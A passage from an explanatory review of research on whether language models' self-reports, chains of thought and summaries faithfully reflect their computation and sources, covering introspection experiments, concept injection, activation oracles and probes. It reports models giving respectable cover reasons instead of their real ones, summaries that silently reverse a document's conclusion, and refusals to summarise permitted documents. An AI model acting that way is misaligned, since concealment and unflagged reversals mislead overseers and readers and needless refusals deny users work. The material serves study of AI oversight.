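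| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% | 70.9% | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% | 14.2% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the models didn't disclose the real reason, they usually gave a respectable one instead, such as wanting a mix of scientific fields. One reply that did disclose it described an unprofessional instruction in the model's private reasoning, so the model had access to the planted text in at least that case.

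The disclosure rates may be too low, because the researchers seem to have asked the follow-up question even when the item was still on the list. If only the lists that left the item out were counted, DeepSeek-R1's 35.3% could rise to as much as 63%, and the 5.1% for extreme reasons to no more than 7%. Developers train models not to express hatred of humans, which may largely explain why models seldom disclosed the extreme reasons, but it can't explain why Qwen3-8B seldom disclosed the plausible ones.

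### What an unreported hint shows

The question is the same with and without the hint, so if adding the hint reliably changes the model's answer, the model must have read and used it, and we can conclude this without a probe. In earlier cases, such as the emotion recordings, the hidden states contained information that the model didn't use in its answer. Here the model used the information in its answer but didn't mention it in its explanation.

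The model may not have registered the hint's influence, so the omission doesn't show that it concealed anything. Researchers know that the hint changed the answer because they have seen the runs with and without it. In the run with the hint, the model can easily repeat that a professor favoured B, but it has no record of what it would have answered otherwise and would have to work that out to say that the hint was decisive.

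A hint can also affect the answer through the written reasoning. According to *Thought Branches* (2025), the hint might lead to an obviously illogical step, change how the model frames the question at the start, or slightly bias each sentence so that the effect builds up. In the last case, the answer does follow from the written argument, but the text leaves out why the model wrote that argument and not another. The paper tests these possibilities by having the model rewrite its reasoning from different points and comparing the answers.

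Other chains of thought hardly affect the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models on tasks that included judging the tone of reviews and solving maths problems, and measured how often each written step was necessary for the answer. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. For o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason with reinforcement learning, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks.

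### Can a model predict its own behaviour?

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models questions such as "If you had to continue this list of animals, what would be the second letter of your answer?" They checked each prediction by giving the model the list in a separate conversation. The models had to predict without writing any reasoning. Before training, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on kinds of text not in its training examples.

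Training could have taught the model facts about its habits that another model could learn as well. Binder and colleagues therefore tested for privileged access, which is information a model has about itself that an outside observer lacks. They trained GPT-4o on examples of Llama-3.1-70B's behaviour, matching the number and mixture of examples Llama had received about itself. Llama still predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points. When they changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself changed too, although this training contained no questions about its behaviour.

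A model could predict the second letter of its own answer by working out what it would write and then reading off the letter. Binder and colleagues call this self-simulation. It gives the model better access to its own behaviour than an observer has, but doesn't require insight into how it produces that behaviour. The models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as stories. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, which could give a model an advantage in predicting itself without any introspection. Song and colleagues found no such advantage on grammar when they compared very similar models.

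Later results conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how they would behave if a prompt were different. Both improved considerably, but each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped other models predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from different families did, even when those models were stronger. An explanation that misdescribes the computation can still help in this way if it reveals what the model tends to do.

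Apparent self-knowledge can also come from reading the text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) cites a study which found that a model, after writing a sentence, could correctly identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens. But high temperatures produce strange sentences, which any reader can notice. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a test that compares a model's judgments of its own temperature with other models' judgments based on the same prompt and sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that models went by the style of the text and were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models.

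Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found the same weakness when models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' hidden states. A simple classifier that saw only the input words, before the model had processed them together, did as well as the models. When the researchers made the labels in one task arbitrary, so that they could not be inferred from the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the most common label.

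### Detecting an injected concept

Researchers can test introspection without this problem by changing a model's hidden states and leaving the text alone. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) made a vector for a concept such as bread by taking a model's hidden state after the request *Tell me about bread* and subtracting the average state for other words. He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind, added the vector to its hidden states on some trials, and asked whether it detected anything. A reply counted as a success only if the model named the concept correctly and reported an injection before naming it. The order mattered because a model that had already named the concept could have inferred it from its own words.

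Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. With nothing injected, none of the Claude models released to the public reported an injection in 100 trials. The vectors also didn't make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. In one failed trial with the concept *ocean*, the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. The results depended heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 20% of trials with no injection and 42% with one, and only two of 50 replies hinted at the concept.

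Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a model why it gave an answer. He put an out-of-place word, such as *bread*, into the model's previous reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called it an accident. When he also injected the vector for bread into the hidden states before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. So its account of what it had meant to say depended partly on earlier hidden states, not just on the visible text.

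Singh and colleagues doubt that success in the detection task shows awareness of hidden states, because a model might notice only that something is odd. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported an injected thought in these trials. When the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a third option, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The commercial Claude models might do better, but Singh and colleagues could not test the version Lindsey used.

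Detecting an injection and naming it may be separate abilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment in open models and found that they did detect some injections, though this depended heavily on the prompt, and that they could not reliably identify what had changed. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that influence whether a model reports a change and which position it names.

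*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied almost every concept injection. But when the researchers applied the model's output layer to earlier layers, they found clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. After the model had read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9% of injections instead of 0.3%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its replies also contained some information about which of nine concepts had been injected, but only 1.05 of a possible 3.17 bits.

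In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared models' reports with a probe's answers. They gave OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the hidden states of one of them, and asked the model which sentence they had altered. Early in training, the probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, the chance rate. In the finished base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. The early gap may exist only because the probe was trained on labelled trials and the model wasn't.

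The later success is also weaker evidence of introspection than it looks. A probe could locate the altered sentence 37.2% of the time even in a network with random weights. The injection leaves a mark that attention carries to later tokens, and a model can learn to respond to that mark without any general ability to inspect itself. The result also depended on the layer. When Rubin and colleagues injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished model's accuracy was only 37.7%.

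Training models to detect injected concepts can make them very accurate at it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that models trained this way reliably detected concepts they had not seen in training, with no false alarms on unaltered runs. Singh and colleagues warn that such training may add a mechanism specific to the task. A model that detects injections well could still explain its other computations incorrectly, for example by saying that it carried the 1 when it added two numbers by a different method.

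### Using a second model to describe hidden states

If a model's own account is unreliable, another model could read its hidden states and describe them. This is the idea of an activation oracle, which *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) writes as

O(y | q, H_ℓ(x))

Here x is the text the original model read, H_ℓ(x) denotes the model's hidden states at layer ℓ, q is a question in ordinary language and y is the oracle's answer. The prompt to the oracle contains placeholder tokens, and the researchers insert one hidden state at each. The oracle receives the question as text, but not x. For instance, one could give it the states from a story about a pilot and ask what the pilot's task is.

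An oracle is usually a copy of the original model with some extra training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that copies generally work better than other models, presumably because they already use the same kind of hidden states. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training includes conversations about hidden states from an earlier project called LatentQA, yes-or-no tasks, and practice in predicting the words before or after a given stretch of hidden states. The original oracles in *Activation Oracles* (2025) learned from about a million such examples, with states taken from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model. Training one for Qwen3-8B took only ten hours on one high-end chip.

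An oracle avoids one weakness of self-reports because the original model doesn't have to answer the question. Unlike an ordinary probe, it can also answer many questions. But the oracle's answer comes from its own answer states and weights, so using one adds a second reading and a second answer, and either can be wrong.

The main danger is that the oracle may reconstruct the text from the hidden states and base its answer on the text alone. *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls this text inversion and says that it makes oracles hard to evaluate. Suppose researchers give an oracle the states from *36 + 59 =* and ask how the model is adding the numbers. If the oracle recovers the two numbers, it can describe carrying the 1, as the original model did, because both learned from the same human explanations. Its answer would seem to describe the hidden states but would be wrong for the same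 reason as the original model's. Training oracles on more varied conversations and giving them states from several layers and tokens at once may improve them, but a correct answer about the text still wouldn't show that the oracle had found anything beyond the text.

Oracles also have biases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked one whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. As with grammar questions, the researchers presented the options in both orders and averaged the results, because the oracle tended to favour the option it had read last. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* studies oracles that further training has left with blind spots for particular concepts. Such an oracle can fail to mention a concept that is present in the hidden states, so the omission isn't evidence that the original model lacks the information.

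An oracle's positive answers need the same checks as a probe's. Researchers could test whether a model given only the text produces the same answers, and whether changing the hidden states changes the oracle's description and the original model's behaviour together.

Some newer tools rely less on a model that answers freely. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that translates the hidden states at each layer into words for every token of a chain of thought, using a projection based on how outputs respond to small changes in those states. A classifier then uses this record to find where the written reasoning departs from the computation. This removes the oracle's freedom to invent an explanation, but the classifier still has to learn from examples that someone has labelled as faithful or not.

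### Three kinds of self-report

Suppose someone asks the model that switched from C to B whether the question mentioned a professor, whether it would have chosen B without that mention, and how it settled on B. Its three replies would not be equally trustworthy.

Whether the question mentioned a professor is a fact about the input, and the model's internal states for the text contain it. In Young's experiments, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning in about 88% of cases. Models also misstate what documents say, but anyone who has the document can check those claims against it.

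Any claim about whether the model would have chosen B anyway is a prediction about its behaviour. Even after training, GPT-4o was right only about half the time on much simpler predictions about itself, and a second model trained on the same behaviour may do just as well. Removing the professor from the prompt and asking the question again several times is a better test. The model's own prediction is mainly useful when repeating the situation would be impractical or impossible.

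How the model settled on B is the hardest to check, because neither the prompt nor a second run shows it. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, researchers can change or delete a step and see whether the answer changes. To study computation the model doesn't write down, they have to trace and alter its hidden states, as in the addition example. A fluent explanation is weak evidence, since the model would probably describe carrying the 1 no matter how it added the numbers.

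Training could add the missing comparison between a model's explanation and its computation. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers measured facts about models' internals, such as how the output changes when they patch a hidden state or remove part of the input, and trained models to state these facts. A model explained its own computations better than other models trained to explain them did, and those other models did better the more they resembled it. This training works only for facts that researchers can already measure, because it requires correct explanations as examples.

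## Summaries and written reasoning that misstate the input

Readers can check a summary against its source, which they can't do with a model's account of how it added 36 and 59. A summary is faithful if it accurately reports its source, even where the source is wrong. The same standard applies when a model restates a problem before solving it.

### Errors in ordinary summaries

Most measurements count the summaries that contain something the source doesn't support. The FaithJudge leaderboard uses a language model to identify these summaries, after giving it examples of errors that people have marked. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports error rates of about 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12% for GPT-4.1, 16% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 21% for Qwen2.5-72B. These are older models, and Vectara, the company behind the leaderboard, has introduced a harder set of articles for models such as GPT-5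 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The percentages depend on how well the judge detects unsupported statements. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), specially trained detectors and general models used as judges both still have trouble finding them. The percentages also don't count what a summary leaves out. The usual test articles are harmless, so they contain little that would lead a model to depart from them.

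### Sources that contradict what the model learned

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests how models summarise claims they have learned to reject, using 940 pairs of documents written for the purpose. Each document announces the result of a large study in about 264 words. The two documents in a pair follow the same template and differ only in their conclusion, which agrees with what models learned in training in one and contradicts it in the other, for example by saying that the MMR vaccine causes autism. The models had to summarise each document in one sentence.

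Another model, Qwen2.5-32B, judged the summaries. It counted a summary as faithful if it reported the conclusion unchanged, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. On a sample of 100, its verdicts agreed closely with those of human annotators. The main measure is the difference between two percentages:

gap = faithful summaries of agreeing documents − faithful summaries of opposing documents

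The gap was positive in all 22 models and training stages that Zahraei and colleagues tested, and ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. These are some of the results:

| Model | Opposing documents summarised faithfully | Gap, safety topics | Gap, facts and maths | Gap, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.7% | 58.0 | 32.7 | −0.3 |
| Tulu-3-70B (before its last training stage) | 65.5% | 63.4 | 21.0 | −1.3 |
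| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.6% | 44.3 | 29.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 39.6 | 15.7 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.2% | 29.5 | 13.7 | 0.3 |

The safety topics are medical and scientific misinformation and social prejudice. The open questions concern politics, history and unsettled science, on which models have no firm position. The gap almost disappears on the open questions, so the models can summarise the template well enough when its conclusion doesn't conflict with their training.

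The gap combines failures that would affect readers very differently. On opposing documents about safety topics, Claude Sonnet refused to write a summary in 46.6% of cases and reversed the conclusion without warning in 1.3%. Tulu-3-70B reversed it without warning in 46.9%. Readers can see that something is missing when a model refuses, but after an unflagged reversal they would believe the opposite of what the document states.

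The judge also marked a summary as unfaithful if it replaced *confirmed* with *claims* or described the document as fabricated. Some of these remarks were accurate, because the researchers had made the documents up and the template contains no data. But a reader can't learn from them what the document concludes.

Silent reversals were very rare with real texts. Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 social media posts containing health misinformation. Between 37% and 46% of the direct summaries were unfaithful, mostly because they softened the claim, but only two of 4,592 outputs reversed it. The softening may be less serious here, because *the writer claims* is a normal way to report a social media post.

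### How much of the gap comes from safety training

The gap grew most during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training stage that teaches a model to favour one response in a pair over the other. In Tulu-3-70B, the gap rose from 4.2 to 31.2 points. On safety topics, silent reversals rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while softened claims rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

Zahraei and colleagues then trained their own models from Llama-3.1-8B, with and without the safety examples in the training data. After DPO, the gap on safety topics was 40.4 points with those examples and 32.9 without them. On facts and maths, removing the examples raised the gap from 20.8 to 25.0. Safety training therefore contributes to the problem, but most of the gap remained without it. Rerunning DPO on pairs in which the preferred response was a faithful summary of an opposing document was more effective. It cut the overall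 gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points, but the researchers didn't test whether it made the model less safe.

### The opposing claim in the hidden states

A model might reverse a document's conclusion because it never encoded that conclusion. To test this, Zahraei and colleagues applied a probe to Gemma-3-27B's hidden state at the last token of each version of 82 documents. The probe distinguished the opposing version from the agreeing one with 98.2% accuracy, so information about the conclusion had evidently reached the end of the input. Similarly, probes could still recover who lived where when Tulu gave the opposite answers. But the two versions of each document contain different words, so the probe may have detected the wording of the claim rather than a conflict with the model's training.

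The second experiment changed the model's output. For each pair, the researchers subtracted one version's state from the other's and found the main direction u along which these differences lie. They then removed that direction from the hidden state h:

h′ = h − (h · u) u

When u is scaled to length one, h′ has no component along u. On 30 selected documents, the number of faithful summaries rose from 18 to 28. Eleven of the 12 unfaithful summaries became faithful, and one of the 18 faithful ones became unfaithful.

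This evidence is promising but weak. The researchers hand-picked the documents, all on safety topics. They meant to include only those that the model had summarised unfaithfully, but the summaries of 18 of the 30 counted as faithful at the start, so their scoring methods seem to disagree. The figure of 28 also comes from keyword matching. When a model judged the summaries in a different small sample, only four of six unfaithful ones became faithful.

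The direction may reflect tone more than faithfulness. One end is associated with *according* and its translations, and the other with words such as *despite* and *although*. Removing the direction may stop the model from distancing itself from the source.

### Where the error enters

When Zahraei and colleagues asked models to reason before summarizing, the gap widened in 17 of the 22 models and training stages. It grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points for Llama-3.1-70B, hardly changed for GPT-4o, and shrank for the later Tulu versions. For the social media posts, reasoning reduced the share of unfaithful summaries in all seven models, from an average of 40.9% to 30.5%. The effect of reasoning seems to depend on the kind of document.

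Claude Sonnet's reasoning often argued that the template was misinformation or a fabrication. Only 10.3% of its summaries of opposing documents were then faithful, and only 42.4% of those of agreeing documents. GPT-4o's unfaithful summaries more often followed reasoning that gave no sign of changing anything. One example makes it possible to see where the change occurs:

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
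| Document | The study confirms that same-sex parents raise psychologically damaged children. |
| Reasoning, first part | It lists the design of the study. |
| Reasoning, second part | It gives the result as "no evidence" for the claim. |
| Summary | The study found no evidence that same-sex parenting causes psychological harm. |

The summary should have reported the document's claim even though the claim is false. The error first appears where the reasoning moves from the study's design to its result, and the summary repeats it. Comparing the summary only with the reasoning would not reveal the error, because the two agree.

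We can't be sure that the wrong sentence in the reasoning caused the wrong summary. The document was still in context, and GPT-4o also reversed claims when it wrote no reasoning first, so the same tendency could have produced both errors. Correcting the sentence and regenerating the summary would help show whether the sentence was the cause.

Logic problems make it easier to tell which text a model is following. In this invented example, the lines A–B, B–C and C–D join four points. The task is to colour each point red or blue so that every line joins a red point to a blue one.

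| Step | The model's reasoning | Comparison with the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lines are A–B, B–C, C–D and A–C. | The line A–C isn't in the problem. |
| 2 | A, B and C are all joined to one another. | This follows only from step 1. |
| 3 | Three points joined to one another need three colours. | This is true. |
| 4 | Two colours are not enough. | This is wrong for the original problem. |

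The error is in step 1. The later steps follow correctly from the restatement, so checking their logic would find no mistake. If the model had answered that A and C are red and B and D are blue, it would have solved the original problem but not the restated one, because the invented line doesn't allow A and C to have the same colour.

Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, found that six reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, added edges that were not in the prompt when solving graph-coloring problems. This happened in both easy and hard problems, and when the same task was described in different terms. The invented edges appear to explain a significant share of every model's wrong answers, and the vast majority for some models.

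Researchers can also insert a false statement into a model's reasoning to see whether the later steps depend on it. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) has another model read the problem and the reasoning so far, then write a plausible but false mathematical statement in the first person, starting with words such as "I remember that".

### A planted error that the model doesn't mention

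In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) used arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the model's answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding 3 and 3 where the problem required multiplying them. The model then continued from the wrong answer. The original question was still in context, so the model could in principle have detected the error and gone back.

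A probe on the hidden states distinguished contexts with a planted error from correct ones almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.98 in all four models and in one model's reasoning mode. But the models gave almost no sign of the error in writing. Without the reasoning mode, none of them expressed doubt in any of their 258 runs each. When asked for a confidence score, the models gave very high or very low values, and their answers were wrong about equally often in both cases.

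The probe's success is less impressive given how much a probe can detect from the visible text alone. A probe on the average of the tokens' initial vectors, before any attention step, already reached an AUC of about 0.91, and it could use only cues in the tokens themselves, such as unusual numbers. Off-by-one errors provide better evidence because they look much like correct answers. Probes trained only on the other four kinds of error still detected them with an AUC above 0.91.

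The same probes could not predict whether an error would spoil the final answer. Their AUC was between 0.47 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. However, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even without a planted error. Each model therefore had fewer than 30 correct answers that an error could spoil, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

Goel and colleagues also tried to use the probe as an alarm. Telling Qwen2.5-3B to recheck its work corrected none of 65 answers. Having it redo the earlier step corrected 21 but made 16 correct answers wrong. Redoing the step also made the alarm go off far less often but improved accuracy only a little, so whatever the probe detected was probably not the main cause of the wrong answers.

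The researchers turned on Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode to see whether reasoning would close the gap. The probe worked as well as before, but accuracy fell from 27.9% to 1.2% on problems with a planted error and from 29.1% to 12.8% on unaltered problems, so the reasoning mode was working badly in general. The model may have had too few tokens to reason with, since its replies to problems with an error averaged only about 90 tokens. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model that reasons well would notice and report the error.

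### Correct answers from the states of failed chains

A chain of thought that ends in a wrong answer may still contain hidden states that could have led to the right one. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested this on 1,319 school maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B solved 84.6% of them with written reasoning and 8.7% when told to give only the answer. The researchers copied the hidden state of one token in the written reasoning into the last token of the answer-only prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

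At least one such patch led to the correct answer for 99.5% of the problems, including all but six of the roughly 200 that Llama had got wrong with written reasoning. But Mehrafarin and colleagues tried every token of the reasoning at about half the layers, which meant nearly 3,000 patches for a typical problem. They could pick out the successful patches only because they knew the correct answers.

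The copied states often led the model to start new reasoning instead of supplying it with an answer. When a patch led the model to write full reasoning despite its instructions, the result was correct 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when the model gave only an answer. States from the first quarter of the reasoning worked best, although the model had probably done little of the arithmetic by then. Part of the effect may therefore come from giving the model a second attempt at the problem. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that models solve some of the problems they initially failed when they try again.

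The content of the states matters. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the successful states with random vectors of the same length, only 20.7% of the patches still led to the correct answer.

In a follow-up, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the method to 25 tasks, including logic puzzles and film recommendations. For each question, they averaged the states that led to a correct answer (c⁺) and those that didn't (c⁻), and combined them into a direction:

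d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

They then turned the last state of the answer-only prompt to point along d, without changing its length. Llama's average accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for written reasoning. On questions Llama had got wrong both with and without reasoning, the direction produced the correct answer 64% of the time. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was 70%.

These numbers are too high a measure of what the chains contain, because the researchers used the correct answer to sort the states. When the correct answer to a true-or-false question is *True*, averaging the states that make the model write *True* may simply produce a direction for writing *True*. This objection applies less to the maths problems, where the direction led Llama to write out short calculations, about 39 tokens long, and Llama did roughly as well as with its full reasoning.

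On questions it had not seen, a probe predicted which states would lead to a correct answer, with an average AUC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. It may have done so partly by recognising easy questions. But nobody has yet turned such predictions into a correction that works without access to the answer. Averaging the directions for a whole task did not improve on the answer-only prompt, and neither did a first attempt to predict a question's direction from the prompt.

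### Which checks find which errors

Someone who oversees a model by reading its summaries usually has the source but no access to hidden states. Different errors then call for different comparisons:

| Error | Check that can find it | Why a quicker check can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The summary adds or reverses a claim | Look for each statement of the summary in the source | The reasoning may contain the same error |
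| The summary weakens a claim | Compare verbs and qualifications with the source | The topic and the basic claim are the same |
| The summary leaves out a claim | Look for each claim of the source in the summary | Every statement in the summary may be true |
| The reasoning alters the problem | Compare the restated facts with the prompt | Every later step may be valid |
| An intermediate result is wrong | Recompute it from the original numbers | The model may sound just as confident |

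When a summary is checked for omissions, the share of claims it appears to preserve can depend on which model listed the claims. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), several models extracted the claims from news articles and then checked whether the summaries supported them. GPT-4o found 22 claims per article on average, and as many as 72 in one, while the other models averaged between 14 and 16.

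A second model used to check a summary can make the same mistake as the model that wrote it. Zahraei and colleagues asked models whether a document supported or contradicted a stated claim, the same judgment an automatic checker has to make. On safety topics, the gap between agreeing and opposing documents averaged 33.0 points across 19 open models, compared with 0.8 on open questions. People should therefore do more of the checking themselves when a source contradicts common knowledge or concerns a topic that safety training covers.

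Exact quotations are easier to check because ordinary software can search for them in the source. When the models had to extract the conclusion in the document's own words instead of answering a question about it, Llama-3.1-70B's gap fell from 39.1 points to 2.5 and GPT-4o's fell from 24.0 to 9.0, but Claude Sonnet's rose from 29.2 to 45.4. A genuine quotation can also mislead if the model leaves out the sentence that qualifies it.

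Telling the model to report only what the document states is less dependable. This instruction raised the share of faithful summaries of opposing documents by 17.5 points for GPT-4o but lowered it by 6.6 points for Gemma-3-12B. Because it told the model not to add its own judgment, it also ruled out the separate disclaimers in which Gemma had openly disagreed with the claims it reported.

As with the paired documents, an overseer can also check an important claim by reversing it in the source and asking for a new summary. If the summary's conclusion stays the same, the model is probably taking it from its weights and not from the document.
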